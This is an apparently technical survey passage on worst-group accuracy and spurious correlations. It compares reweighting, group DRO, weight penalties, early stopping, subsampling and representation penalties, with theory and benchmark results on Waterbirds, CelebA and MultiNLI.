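|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Linear | None | Same solution as ERM from the same starting point |
| Squared error | Very wide network | None | Almost the same predictions as ERM |
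| Squared error | Very wide network | Too weak to prevent a close fit | Predictions close to those of ERM without a penalty |
| Logistic | Linear | None | Maximum-margin direction, as with ERM |
| Logistic | Very wide network | Too weak to prevent a close fit | Same labels as a fixed maximum-margin classifier, except near its boundary |

For a linear model with squared error, the example weights change only how much of each training input a step adds to the parameters, so training still ends at the only solution it can reach that fits all the labels. Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, on which ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all led to the same linear model.

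An L2 penalty has little effect unless it is strong enough to prevent an almost perfect fit to the training data. For squared error, if the training loss falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most an amount proportional to √ε.

For the logistic loss, the guarantee is looser and covers only inputs on which the maximum-margin classifier's output exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/√(−ln 2ε). Reducing ε from a thousandth to a millionth lowers this threshold by only 31%, so the weights could still matter for many inputs near the boundary.

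Unlike the nearly linear wide networks in this theory, ordinary networks learn new features during training, and the example weights might influence which ones. The theorems also assume that training continues indefinitely. They do not imply that the solution shared by all the weightings is bad for minority groups. If better data or pretraining makes ERM's solution good for those groups, the reweighted solution will be good for them too.

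### Losses that scale the scores

The exponential loss turns a weight into a shift in the score, because multiplying an exponential adds to its exponent. With a loss that shrinks more slowly, such as 1/score, the weight scales the score instead. A weight of 10 gives 10/score, which equals 1/(score/10). This scaling matters just as much when all the scores are large.

Wang and colleagues proposed a loss of this kind, equal to 1/(score − β + 1)^α for scores above a threshold β and similar to an ordinary loss below it. They proved that, with this loss, gradient descent on separable data tends towards the direction that minimises Σᵢ wᵢ/scoreᵢ^α, where wᵢ is the weight of example i, among linear classifiers of length 1 that fit all the data. Unlike the maximum-margin direction, this direction depends on the weights.

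Another way to obtain a scaling is to multiply the score inside the exponential loss. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combined this with weights and shifts in the vector-scaling (VS) loss:

ω · ln(1 + e^(ι − Δ·score))

Each group has its own weight ω, shift ι and scale Δ. For large scores, ω is multiplied by e^ι, so the effect of a shift fades just as that of a weight does. Kini and colleagues proved that on separable data, only the scales affect the final direction of a linear classifier. That direction is that of the smallest weight vector giving every example a score of at least 1/Δ, where Δ is the scale of the example's group. If a minority group has Δ = 1/2 and the majority has Δ = 1, minority examples must score at least 2 and majority examples at least 1.

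The table shows the ratio of the two scores in the earlier two-example model. In the first two columns of results, the example at x = 1 has a weight of 10, and in the last it has Δ = 1/2 instead. The 1/score column does not account for the start of training, when the loss has a different form.

| Training time t | Weight 10, exponential loss | Weight 10, loss 1/score | Δ = 1/2, exponential loss |
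|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.43 | 2.15 | 1.48 |
| 10,000 | 1.23 | 2.15 | 1.72 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.12 | 2.15 | 1.85 |
| Limit | 1 | 2.15 | 2 |

The figure of 2.15 is the cube root of 10. Weighting an example raises its score, which weakens its pull on the model, so its pull ends up only 2.15 times as strong as the other example's. If the majority has τ times as many examples as the minority, each minority example needs a weight of about τ³ to balance the two groups' total pulls. Wang and colleagues proved that weights of this size make the test error vanish in one setting with two imbalanced classes, where the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe. The proof requires the number of input dimensions to exceed the cube of the number of examples.

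They also tested the loss on neural networks without regularisation, and kept training after the networks reached 100% training accuracy. One dataset had ten times as many cats as dogs, and the other was 2% of CelebA, with only 33 blond men. Weighting had little effect with cross-entropy but improved accuracy on balanced test sets with the new loss, which beat weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9%. Raising the weights to a higher power helped further. After extensive tuning, the VS loss did about as well as the new loss on CelebA and two points better on cats and dogs.

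Early in training, scaling slows the example that should end up with the larger score. When all scores are zero, Δ = 1/2 halves that example's pull, just as a weight of 1/2 would. At t = 1 in the two-example model, its score is 0.81, while the other example's is 1.10. Also giving that example a weight of 4, or a shift of ln 4, removes the delay and keeps the ratio of the scores at exactly 2 throughout. Shifts and weights can therefore be useful early on, even though they don't affect the final direction.

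Kini and colleagues compared these adjustments on Waterbirds, training a pretrained ResNet-50 for 300 passes. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of worst-group accuracy, in per cent, over ten runs.

| Loss | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 68.1 ± 2.2 |
| Shifts only | 70.1 ± 2.6 |
| Scales only | 75.4 ± 2.2 |
| Scales and shifts | 76.7 ± 2.3 |

Scaling clearly helped, but the extra gains from shifts were small enough to be due to chance. This matches the theory, although the network still misclassified almost a quarter of the worst group.

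Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, proved a similar result for data with a core and a spurious feature. They set each group's scale roughly in proportion to its size and choose the weights or shifts to prevent the slow start. The worst-group error is then at most

Q(c·R/√d)

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, c is a constant, R is the combined squared strength of the two features and d is the number of input dimensions. If R grows faster than √d, the error tends to zero however imbalanced the groups are. With shifts or weights alone, it can stay above a fixed level when the imbalance is severe and the spurious feature is as strong as the core one.

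The model in this proof is linear and fits every training example, so interpolation does not always rule out good worst-group accuracy. But the theorem assumes that d is larger than the square of the number of examples and that the core feature is at least as strong as the spurious one.

### When every interpolating classifier fails

A better loss may not be enough if the spurious feature is stronger. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved this for data from two environments, such as two hospitals. Each input has the form

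x = y·μc + θ·y·μs + Gaussian noise

where y is the label, +1 or −1, and μc and μs are the directions of the core and spurious features. In the first environment θ is 1, so the spurious feature agrees with the label. In the second it has another value, such as 0, which makes the spurious feature uninformative. The aim is a linear classifier that works for every θ between −1 and 1, and its robust error is its error at the worst of these values. The learning method knows which environment each training example comes from.

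Wald and colleagues showed that one can choose the strengths of the features, the noise and the number of dimensions so that each of these statements holds with at least 99% probability:

- A two-stage method that does not fit every training example has a robust error below any target set in advance.
- The average of all the vectors yᵢxᵢ, used as a classifier, fits every training example with a positive margin.
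- Every method that fits all the training examples with more than a chosen minimum margin has a robust error of at least 50%.

The theorem requires more than 65 examples from each environment and more dimensions than examples. It also assumes that the directions of the two features are random, so that nobody can build them into a method beforehand. The minimum margin must be positive but can be arbitrarily small.

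The proof shows that no classifier does much better than a weighted sum of the vectors yᵢxᵢ. In high dimensions these vectors are nearly perpendicular, so an example's score comes mostly from its own coefficient. Fitting all the examples therefore requires mostly positive coefficients. But every vector from the first environment contains μc + μs, so with positive coefficients the spurious μs terms add up.

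A method that is allowed to make training errors can cancel the spurious component μs. If θ is 0.5 in the second environment, the average vector there is about μc + 0.5μs, compared with μc + μs in the first. Twice the second average minus the first leaves only μc. This combination gives negative coefficients to the examples from the first environment, so the classifier gets many of them wrong. The two-stage method finds such a combination by fitting one classifier per environment on half the data, then using the other half to choose how to combine them. It requires the average score of positive examples to be the same in both environments. The second stage fits only two numbers, so it cannot memorise the data.

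A classifier based on μc alone would also, with high probability, fit all the training examples, but no method can tell it apart from the many others that do.

This result requires the spurious feature to be stronger than the core one, so it is compatible with that of Behnia and colleagues. Under the theorem's formula, the two features can be of comparable strength only if the first environment has at least 4,600 examples for each one from the second. With less imbalance, the core feature must be much weaker. The margin requirement also excludes classifiers that follow a good rule and make tiny exceptions for individual training points. A deep network might be able to learn such a classifier, so the theorem does not establish that interpolating networks must fail.

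In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, group DRO and four methods designed to make classifiers ignore the environment beat ERM in low dimensions. As the number of dimensions increased, these methods fitted all the training data and their advantage shrank, while the two-stage method continued to work.

Wald and colleagues then trained random-feature models on Waterbirds, similar to the 2020 models. They penalised the difference in false negative rate (the share of one type of bird that the classifier misses) between the two backgrounds. In ordinary training, the penalty reduced this difference for small models but stopped working at about 1,000 features, where the models began to interpolate. In the two-stage method, it reduced the difference by an average of 20% at all model sizes. This supports the prediction that such penalties fail at interpolation,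 but a smaller difference between backgrounds does not necessarily mean higher accuracy on the worst group.

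## Weight penalties, early stopping and training for the worst group

Group weights lose most of their effect once a network has fitted every training example, so preventing a perfect fit might restore that effect. Sagawa and colleagues tested this in 2019 by combining strong weight penalties or early stopping with group DRO, which trains for the worst-performing group. On CelebA, early stopping with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 88.3%, while early stopping with ordinary training lowered it to 25.0%.

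### How group DRO works

Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; (xᵢ, yᵢ)), summing over the examples i in group g

where n_g is the number of examples in the group. On Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land determine the whole objective for as long as their average loss is the highest. Training requires the group of every example, but the finished network needs only the image.

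An earlier algorithm trained on the worst group at each step, which could be unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead give each group a weight and change the weights gradually. The weights always sum to 1. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a group at random, and then an example from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size and the loss is that of the example.
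3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, multiplied by its group's weight.

Suppose four groups each have a weight of 0.25, η is 0.1, and the example is a waterbird on land with a loss of 2. The update multiplies its group's weight by e^0.2, or 1.22. After rescaling, that weight is 0.29 and the others are 0.24. Ten such draws in a row would raise the group's weight to 0.71. As the network gets better at waterbirds on land, their loss falls and the other groups' weights can catch up.

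Sagawa and colleagues proved that, for convex losses, averaging the parameters over T steps gives a worst-group training loss that exceeds the minimum by at most an amount proportional to 1/√T. The guarantee does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. In practice, the algorithm takes about as long per pass over the data as ordinary training.

Group DRO can improve worst-group accuracy even when the groups are not exactly right. In one CelebA experiment, the researchers replaced gender with lipstick-wearing and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO trained on these groups reached 78.9% worst-group accuracy on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when trained on the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. All three models used a strong weight penalty.

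### The 2019 experiments

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI. In the standard setting, they trained to convergence, with an L2 penalty of λ = 0.0001 for the image networks and dropout but no L2 penalty for BERT. In the strong-penalty setting, they raised λ to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, 10,000 and 1,000 times the standard value. For early stopping, they trained the image networks for one pass through the data and BERT for three. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

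| Dataset | Regularisation | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong L2 penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

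Stronger regularisation lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on both image datasets and helped only when combined with group DRO. A strongly regularised network cannot fit every training example, and ERM leaves errors on the examples that affect the average loss least. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified 97.6% of all training images correctly but only 35.7% of those in the worst group. Under the same penalty, group DRO classified 97.5% of the worst training group correctly and kept much of that accuracy on new images.

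Early stopping on Waterbirds also shows that ERM can fail without memorising the exceptions. After one pass through the training data, its worst-group accuracy was 7.1% in training and 6.7% in testing. There was almost no generalisation gap because the network had not learned to classify these birds even in training. Preventing memorisation does not help if nothing in the objective stops the network from relying on the background.

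The cost in average accuracy was modest. The regularised group DRO models scored between 0.7 and 4.1 percentage points below standard ERM.

Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO brought no improvement under standard settings, which is true of CelebA and nearly true of MultiNLI. But on Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points, a gain they do not mention. Every group has at least 642 test images, so the choice of test images cannot explain the difference, though variation between training runs might explain some of it. The effect of group weights fades slowly, so 300 passes through the training data may also have been too few to remove it.

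A strong weight penalty interacts with batch normalisation, so the researchers had to lower the learning rate, by a factor of 100 on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA. The lower learning rate could explain part of the difference between the strong-penalty results and those from the standard settings. The comparison between ERM and group DRO under the same penalty does not have this problem.

An L2 penalty did not improve BERT's worst-group accuracy. The researchers tried seven strengths from 0.01 to 10, and accuracy was either about the same as without a penalty or lower. The benefit on MultiNLI came from stopping early, so the 2019 results do not show that weight penalties help language models.

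### Adjusting for group size

Even with a strong penalty, small groups had larger generalisation gaps. In the Waterbirds model trained with group DRO, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. A network with equal training losses in all groups would therefore still do worse on new waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding an estimate of the gap to each group's loss:

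minimise over θ: max over groups g of (average training loss in g + C/√n_g)

The constant C sets the size of the adjustment, and validation accuracy determines its value. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, the adjustment is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training therefore treats the waterbirds on land as the worse of these two groups until their loss is 0.23 below that of the landbirds. With C = 4, the adjustment was too large, and the small groups did better while the large ones did worse.

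On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8%, equivalent to classifying two more of the test set's 180 blond men correctly. The same adjustment would not affect ERM, because adding constants to an average loss does not change which parameters minimise it.

### L2 penalties and model size

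In the appendix to the 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues varied the L2 penalty more systematically, from 10⁻⁹ to 100, in models with 10,000 random features trained on Waterbirds and on the simulated data.

With ERM, worst-group error was high at every penalty strength. With reweighting, it was lowest when the penalty was strong enough to keep the model from fitting all the training data. Average error was lowest with almost no penalty, so choosing the penalty by average error would have led to poor results for the worst group. The penalty had little effect on small models, which could not fit all the data even without it.

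A strong penalty also made large reweighted models less harmful to minority groups, but not always better than small ones. With λ = 0.1, a model too small to fit the training data still had the lowest worst-group error on CelebA and in the simulation, while larger models did better on Waterbirds. Raising λ to 10 gave larger models the advantage in the simulation too. The researchers did not test every penalty strength on CelebA because each would have needed its own learning rate.

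### Why a penalty can increase reliance on a spurious feature

Bombari and Mondelli offer an explanation for the failure of penalties under ERM. They measure a model's reliance on a spurious feature using composite inputs, which might combine the background from a photograph of a boat with an unrelated object, such as a truck. The measure is the covariance between the model's output for the composite and the label of the original photograph, and it is zero if the model ignores the background. In linear regression with more examples than input dimensions, this covariance rises from about zero as the penalty λ increases, peaks and then returns towards zero.

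A model with only two inputs shows why. Let the target equal the core input, let the spurious input have a correlation of 0.9 with it, and let both have variance 1. With unlimited data and squared error, the best weights under a penalty of λ are

core weight = 1 − λ(1 + λ)/D

spurious weight = 0.9λ/D, where D = (1 + λ)² − 0.81

| λ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious weight ÷ core weight |
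|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.88 |

The penalty spreads the weight across both features because two medium-sized weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large one. Once λ exceeds 0.44, the spurious weight falls again, but only because all the weights are shrinking, and its ratio to the core weight keeps growing. A classifier's decision depends on the sign of its score, not its size, so this ratio is a better guide than the spurious weight alone to how a strong penalty affects classification.

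If the groups are weighted equally, the spurious input no longer correlates with the target. The 0.9 in the formula then becomes 0, and the model's weight on the spurious input is also 0, whatever the penalty. This fits the experiments, in which strong penalties helped reweighting and group DRO but not ERM.

Bombari and Mondelli also proved that the penalty with the lowest test error on ordinary data lies in the range where reliance on the spurious feature still increases with the penalty. Using the spurious feature helps on ordinary data because boats in the test set have blue backgrounds too. The theorem assumes that the core inputs are uncorrelated with one another and that there are many more examples than inputs.

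Removing the weight penalty does not stop overparameterised models from relying on spurious features. When Bombari and Mondelli trained a two-layer network on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, it relied on the spurious feature even with practically no penalty. This agrees with their earlier result that a large random-feature model behaves as if it had a built-in penalty.

### Reweighting and better-tuned baselines

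Reweighting also gives small groups more influence, but its weights stay fixed, whereas those in group DRO change with the groups' losses. Sagawa and colleagues proved in the 2019 paper that, for convex losses, the group DRO solution also minimises the weighted loss for some set of fixed weights. But those weights depend on the solution, so nobody knows them in advance.

For other losses, suitable weights may not exist. Suppose a model can reach three solutions, with losses on two groups of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). Group DRO picks the third because its highest group loss is 0.6, compared with 1 for the others. With fixed weights that sum to 1, the third solution always has a weighted loss of 0.6, while at least one of the others has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so reweighting never picks the third.

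The practical difference may be small. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared the methods again with a wider search, trying 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and other settings for each method, with five runs of each. Both studies reweighted by drawing examples from every group equally often, and chose the settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

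| Dataset | ERM, 2019 | Reweighting, 2019 | Group DRO, 2019 | ERM, 2021 | Reweighting, 2021 | Group DRO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 | 85.5 | 87.6 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 79.7 | 84.3 | 86.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 78.0 |

Group DRO was clearly better than reweighting only on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest this is because few sentences contain a negation word. Balancing the groups removes the correlation completely but discards too much useful data, whereas group DRO can adjust more flexibly. On the image datasets, the 2021 differences between the two methods are within the variation across runs. In the 2019 search, group DRO also had an extra setting to tune, the constant C.

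More surprisingly, better tuning raised ERM's worst-group accuracy by 22 points on Waterbirds and 32 on CelebA. On Waterbirds, its best runs used batches of about four images, compared with 128 in 2019. Small batches are a plausible cause of the gain because they make the gradient steps noisier, which can act as implicit regularisation. On CelebA, the best ERM run used a weight decay of 0.1, the same strength that had produced 37.8% in the 2019 experiments with strong penalties, but its learning rate was ten times higher. A strong penalty therefore does not always leave ERM with poor worst-group accuracy.

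Idrissi and colleagues also restricted the choice to weakly regularised models, with a weight decay of 0.0001 and no early stopping. Averaged over these three datasets and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell by 9.4 points for ERM, 12 for reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO. ERM lost nearly as much as the methods that use groups in training. This seems to contradict the 2019 finding that regularisation helps only with a group-aware objective, but here ERM also had access to the groups, through the validation data. The restriction also meant that they could no longer pick the best point in a long training run, so some of the loss may come from that rather than from weaker regularisation.

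The best weight decay and training length varied widely between methods and datasets. On Waterbirds, reweighting worked best with a weight decay of 1.0 and about 3 passes through the data. Group DRO worked best with the same weight decay and 6 passes, and ERM with a weight decay of 0.001 and about 257 passes. On CelebA, group DRO needed only the weak default penalty if training stopped after about 15 of the 60 passes, so early stopping and weight penalties can partly replace each other.

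### Penalties on what the network represents

An L2 penalty discourages large weights regardless of which features they compute. Some newer methods instead penalise the network's representation, the list of numbers its last layer receives for each image.

*Elastic Representation* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines two such penalties. The nuclear norm measures the total variation of a batch's representations across directions, and penalising it removes the weaker directions. This can discard a useful feature that correlates strongly with another, such as a bird's wing when its head is enough to classify it. A penalty on the sum of the representations' squared values counteracts this by favouring solutions that keep both features. Neither penalty requires group labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

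| Training method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, with penalties | CelebA | CelebA, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.0 | 79.8 | 45.0 | 52.6 |
| Reweighting | 88.0 | 89.1 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| Group DRO | 86.7 | 88.8 | 86.3 | 91.4 |

The figures without the penalties come from earlier papers, so differences in training could explain part of the gains. Wen and colleagues did test ordinary weight decay on the last layer themselves, which gives a fairer comparison. ERM with weight decay reached 78.9% on Waterbirds, almost as high as with the new penalties, and 44.8% on CelebA. The new penalties had a clear advantage over weight decay only on CelebA, where ERM trained with them still misclassified almost half of the blond men.

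Stronger penalties on CelebA increased accuracy for blond men and women and reduced it for non-blond men and women. When the researchers made the non-blond groups rarer than the blond ones, the pattern reversed. The penalties may therefore work partly by making the network more likely to predict the rarer label, which would raise accuracy for the worst group even if the network relied on gender as much as before.

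Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, use group labels to aim the penalty at the spurious feature. They average the representations in each group and calculate two directions from those averages. On Waterbirds, the spurious direction is the average difference between the same type of bird on different backgrounds, and the core direction is the average difference between the two types on the same background. Their training loss combines a worst-group loss like that of group DRO with a penalty for using the spurious direction and a reward for using the core direction.

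The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds, 91.4% on CelebA and 76.8% on MultiNLI, compared with 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7% for the best group DRO results of 2019. The gain on these benchmarks is therefore small at best. It was much larger when minority examples were extremely rare. On coloured digits, when colour matched the label in 95% of the training examples, worst-group accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 70.7% for group DRO. When colour matched in 99%, it was 56.0%, compared with 38.7%. When one group was missing from the training data, it was 59.6%, compared with 44.1%. Group DRO can raise the weight of a group only if the training data contain it, while a penalty on the spurious direction can use evidence from the other groups about the effect of colour.

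Ordinary weight decay can also account for effects that researchers might credit to a more elaborate method. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) examines methods that use masks to mark the parts of an image that a network should ignore. The accuracy of four of these methods hardly depended on how many training images had masks, but it did depend on the strength of weight decay.

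### Dropout and data augmentation

There is less evidence on dropout, but it gives little reason to expect ordinary dropout to help. All the 2019 experiments with BERT used dropout, and under standard settings ERM still classified 99.9% of the worst training group correctly but only 65.7% of the worst test group. Byrd and Lipton found that dropout did not restore the effect of reweighting. Nanfack and Belilovsky did improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA with a different kind of dropout, which assigns fixed neurons to each example and switches those neurons off after training.

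Data augmentation greatly improves average accuracy on photographs, but the usual alterations do not separate a bird from its background. A cropped or mirrored photograph of a landbird in a forest usually still shows a forest. Sagawa and colleagues trained their image networks without augmentation, so they did not test its effect.

The benchmark paper *Change is Hard* (2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, choosing each method's settings from 16 random combinations. One of the methods was Mixup, which trains a network on weighted averages of two inputs and of their labels. The table shows mean worst-group accuracy in per cent over three runs, for networks trained and tuned without group labels.

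| Dataset | ERM | Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 77.5 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 66.8 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 65.8 |
| MetaShift | 82.1 | 79.0 |
| Average of all 12 datasets | 59.9 | 60.0 |

Mixup helped on Waterbirds but made no difference overall. Group DRO averaged 64.5%, even though it had to use the classes as its groups. Augmentation is more promising when it targets the spurious feature. *DDB* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate training images that break the correlation. Unlike Mixup, targeted augmentation requires someone to know or discover the spurious feature.

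### Choosing settings by average or worst-group accuracy

The effect of a regulariser depends heavily on how people choose its strength. They usually train several networks with different strengths and keep the one that does best on validation data, but the network that does best on average may do poorly on the worst group.

*Just Train Twice* (2021) measured this for three methods that do not use group labels in training. Its own method, Just Train Twice, trains a network briefly by ERM, then trains a second network on data that repeats many times the examples the first one misclassified. Learning from Failure gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased network does poorly on. CVaR DRO trains on the fixed fraction of examples with the highest loss. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, by the type of validation accuracy used for tuning.

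| Method | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |

Tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker L2 penalties and longer training, as one would expect from the 2020 sweeps and Bombari and Mondelli's analysis. These methods need no group labels for training, but to work well they need group labels for validation.

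Having group labels for training does not solve the problem either. In the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, choosing settings by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.6 points for ERM, 17.2 for reweighting and 14.9 for group DRO, averaged over four datasets. ERM with group labels only for validation reached 73.5%, while group DRO with group labels only for training reached about 65.6%. On this evidence, if only one of the two sets can be labelled by group, the validation set is the better choice, and it is usually smaller.

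When no group labels are available, worst-class accuracy may be a workable guide to when to stop training. *Change is Hard* compared stopping rules with the best possible choice. On six datasets, stopping at the highest overall validation accuracy left worst-group accuracy an average of 15.0 points below that choice. Stopping when the accuracy of the worst class was highest left it only 1.8 points below. On CelebA the gaps were 18.6 and 5.0 points. The worst-class rule probably works well there because blond men belong to the rarer class, so a network with low accuracy on blond people in general also has low accuracy on blond men. The rule could be less reliable when the classes are the same size and the worst group is a small part of one of them.

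Worst-group validation accuracy is also a noisy measure. It is easier to use on Waterbirds than it would often be in practice, because the Waterbirds validation set has the same balanced backgrounds as the test set. Its 1,199 images include about 130 waterbirds on land, so an accuracy of 85% in that group has a standard error of about 3 points. If the validation set had the same proportions as the training data, it would include only about 14 of these birds, and the standard error would be almost 10 points. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be harder in that case.

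Tuning still needs fairly little validation data if the groups are balanced. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy when tuned on a tenth of the validation set, or 119 images, but 76.0% when tuned on a twentieth. On CelebA, a twentieth, or 993 images, was enough.

*ShakyPrepend* (2026), which studies learning methods for many groups at once, used simulated data to compare tuning by worst-group loss with tuning by overall loss. Tuning by worst-group loss improved the worst group when the sample was large, but overall loss was often more reliable for small samples, even for the worst group. Having many groups can also make worst-group accuracy less reliable for choosing settings, because the lowest of many noisy accuracies may be low by chance. In *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), when there were many groups, choosing settings by the average accuracy of the three worst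 groups gave better worst-group test accuracy than using the single worst group. *SpurCon* (2026), a method for medical images, accounts for variation between training runs by choosing the settings with the highest value of mean worst-group accuracy minus its standard deviation across runs.

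## Removing majority data and retraining the last layer

A strong weight penalty makes group weights effective by keeping a network from fitting all its training data. Subsampling instead discards random examples from the larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest, then trains by ERM and lets the network fit all the remaining data. In the 2020 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, a large network trained on 3.4% of the CelebA images had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Other researchers trained the network on all the data and then corrected only its last layer, often with equally good results.

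### Fewer examples to memorise

In the earlier example with 900 majority and 100 minority examples, a model that used the spurious feature had to memorise 100 examples, and one that used the core feature had to memorise about 159. Subsampling keeps all 100 minority examples but only 100 of the majority examples. The spurious feature still leaves 100 examples to memorise, but the core feature now leaves only about 32, or 15.9% of 200.

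Reweighting cannot change these counts. Giving each minority example nine times the weight also balances the groups, but a network that interpolates must still fit all 1,000 examples.

Removing majority examples changes the smallest weights that fit the data. In the linear model with v = 1, the core-only solution for the 200 remaining examples has an expected squared norm of about 93. A model without the core feature has a squared norm of at least 200, which it reaches by ignoring the spurious feature and memorising every example. The minimum-norm solution is now the core-only one, because any weight on the spurious feature would hurt one half of the data as much as it helped the other. The minimum-norm solution's error on new minority examples falls from 59% before subsampling to 16% after.

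The table gives test errors for the CelebA networks of 2020.

| Network and training | Training images | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best small network, reweighted | 162,770 | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large network, subsampled | 5,548 | 11.1% | 15.1% |
| Large network, ERM | 162,770 | 4.6% | Over 50% |

If blond men were the worst group in both of the first two rows, the improvement of 10.5 points has a standard error of about 4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The trend with size also reversed, with larger models now having lower worst-group error on CelebA, Waterbirds and the simulated data. The strength of the L2 penalty made little difference to the subsampled models.

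However, subsampling raises the average error from 4.6% to 11.1%. Some of this increase is probably unrelated to gender. Half of the people in the subsampled images are blond, compared with 15% in the full training set, so the network is likely to label too many people blond when tested on images with the original proportions.

### How extra data can shift the boundary

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, explain the benefit of subsampling without counting memorised examples. They note that classical learning theory cannot explain it, because discarding data enlarges the set of classifiers that fit the remaining examples, which can only weaken a guarantee that covers all of them. The explanation must depend on which of these classifiers training produces, and for linear models that is the maximum-margin one.

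Suppose each example is a single number. The majority class is centred on −4 and the minority class on 4, and both are Gaussian with variance 1. The maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the highest majority example and the lowest minority example. The larger a class is, the further its most extreme example tends to lie from the centre:

| Training data | Highest majority example | Lowest minority example | Boundary |
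|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 majority, 100 minority | −0.15 | 1.49 | 0.67 |
| 100 majority, 100 minority | −1.49 | 1.49 | 0 |

These figures are averages over many samples. The extra majority data push the boundary towards the minority class. With the boundary at 0.67, about 0.04% of new minority examples fall on the wrong side, compared with 0.003% when it is at 0.

The effect depends on the tails of the distribution. If both classes are uniformly distributed, even a modest sample nearly reaches the distribution's hard edge, so more data hardly move the boundary and subsampling makes no difference. When the classes are equal in size but the groups within them are not, the imbalance tilts the boundary instead. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that subsampling again helps with Gaussian tails but not with uniform data, and extended their results to inputs with many noise dimensions.

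The one-dimensional theory explains the direction of the effect better than its size. It assumes the classes are far enough apart for a boundary to separate all the training data, so the errors it predicts are small. With m minority examples, the predicted error of ERM on the minority is at most roughly 1/m. For the 56 waterbirds on land, that would be less than 2%, but ERM's worst-group error in 2020 was about 44%. Noise dimensions that allow memorisation, or features that do not capture the bird well, must account for most of the difference.

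### Simple balancing and more elaborate methods

In their 2021 comparison, Idrissi and colleagues balanced either the groups or only the classes, by discarding examples (subsampling) or by drawing the rarer ones more often. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The weak-regularisation column shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when they allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping.

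| Method | Group labels in training | Worst-group accuracy | Loss with weak regularisation | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5 | 9.4 | 39 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1 | 9.9 | 74 |
| Class subsampling | No | 69.6 | 8.5 | 19 |
| Class reweighting | No | 76.2 | 6.5 | 39 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 78.4 | 12.0 | 33 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5 | 10.3 | 39 |

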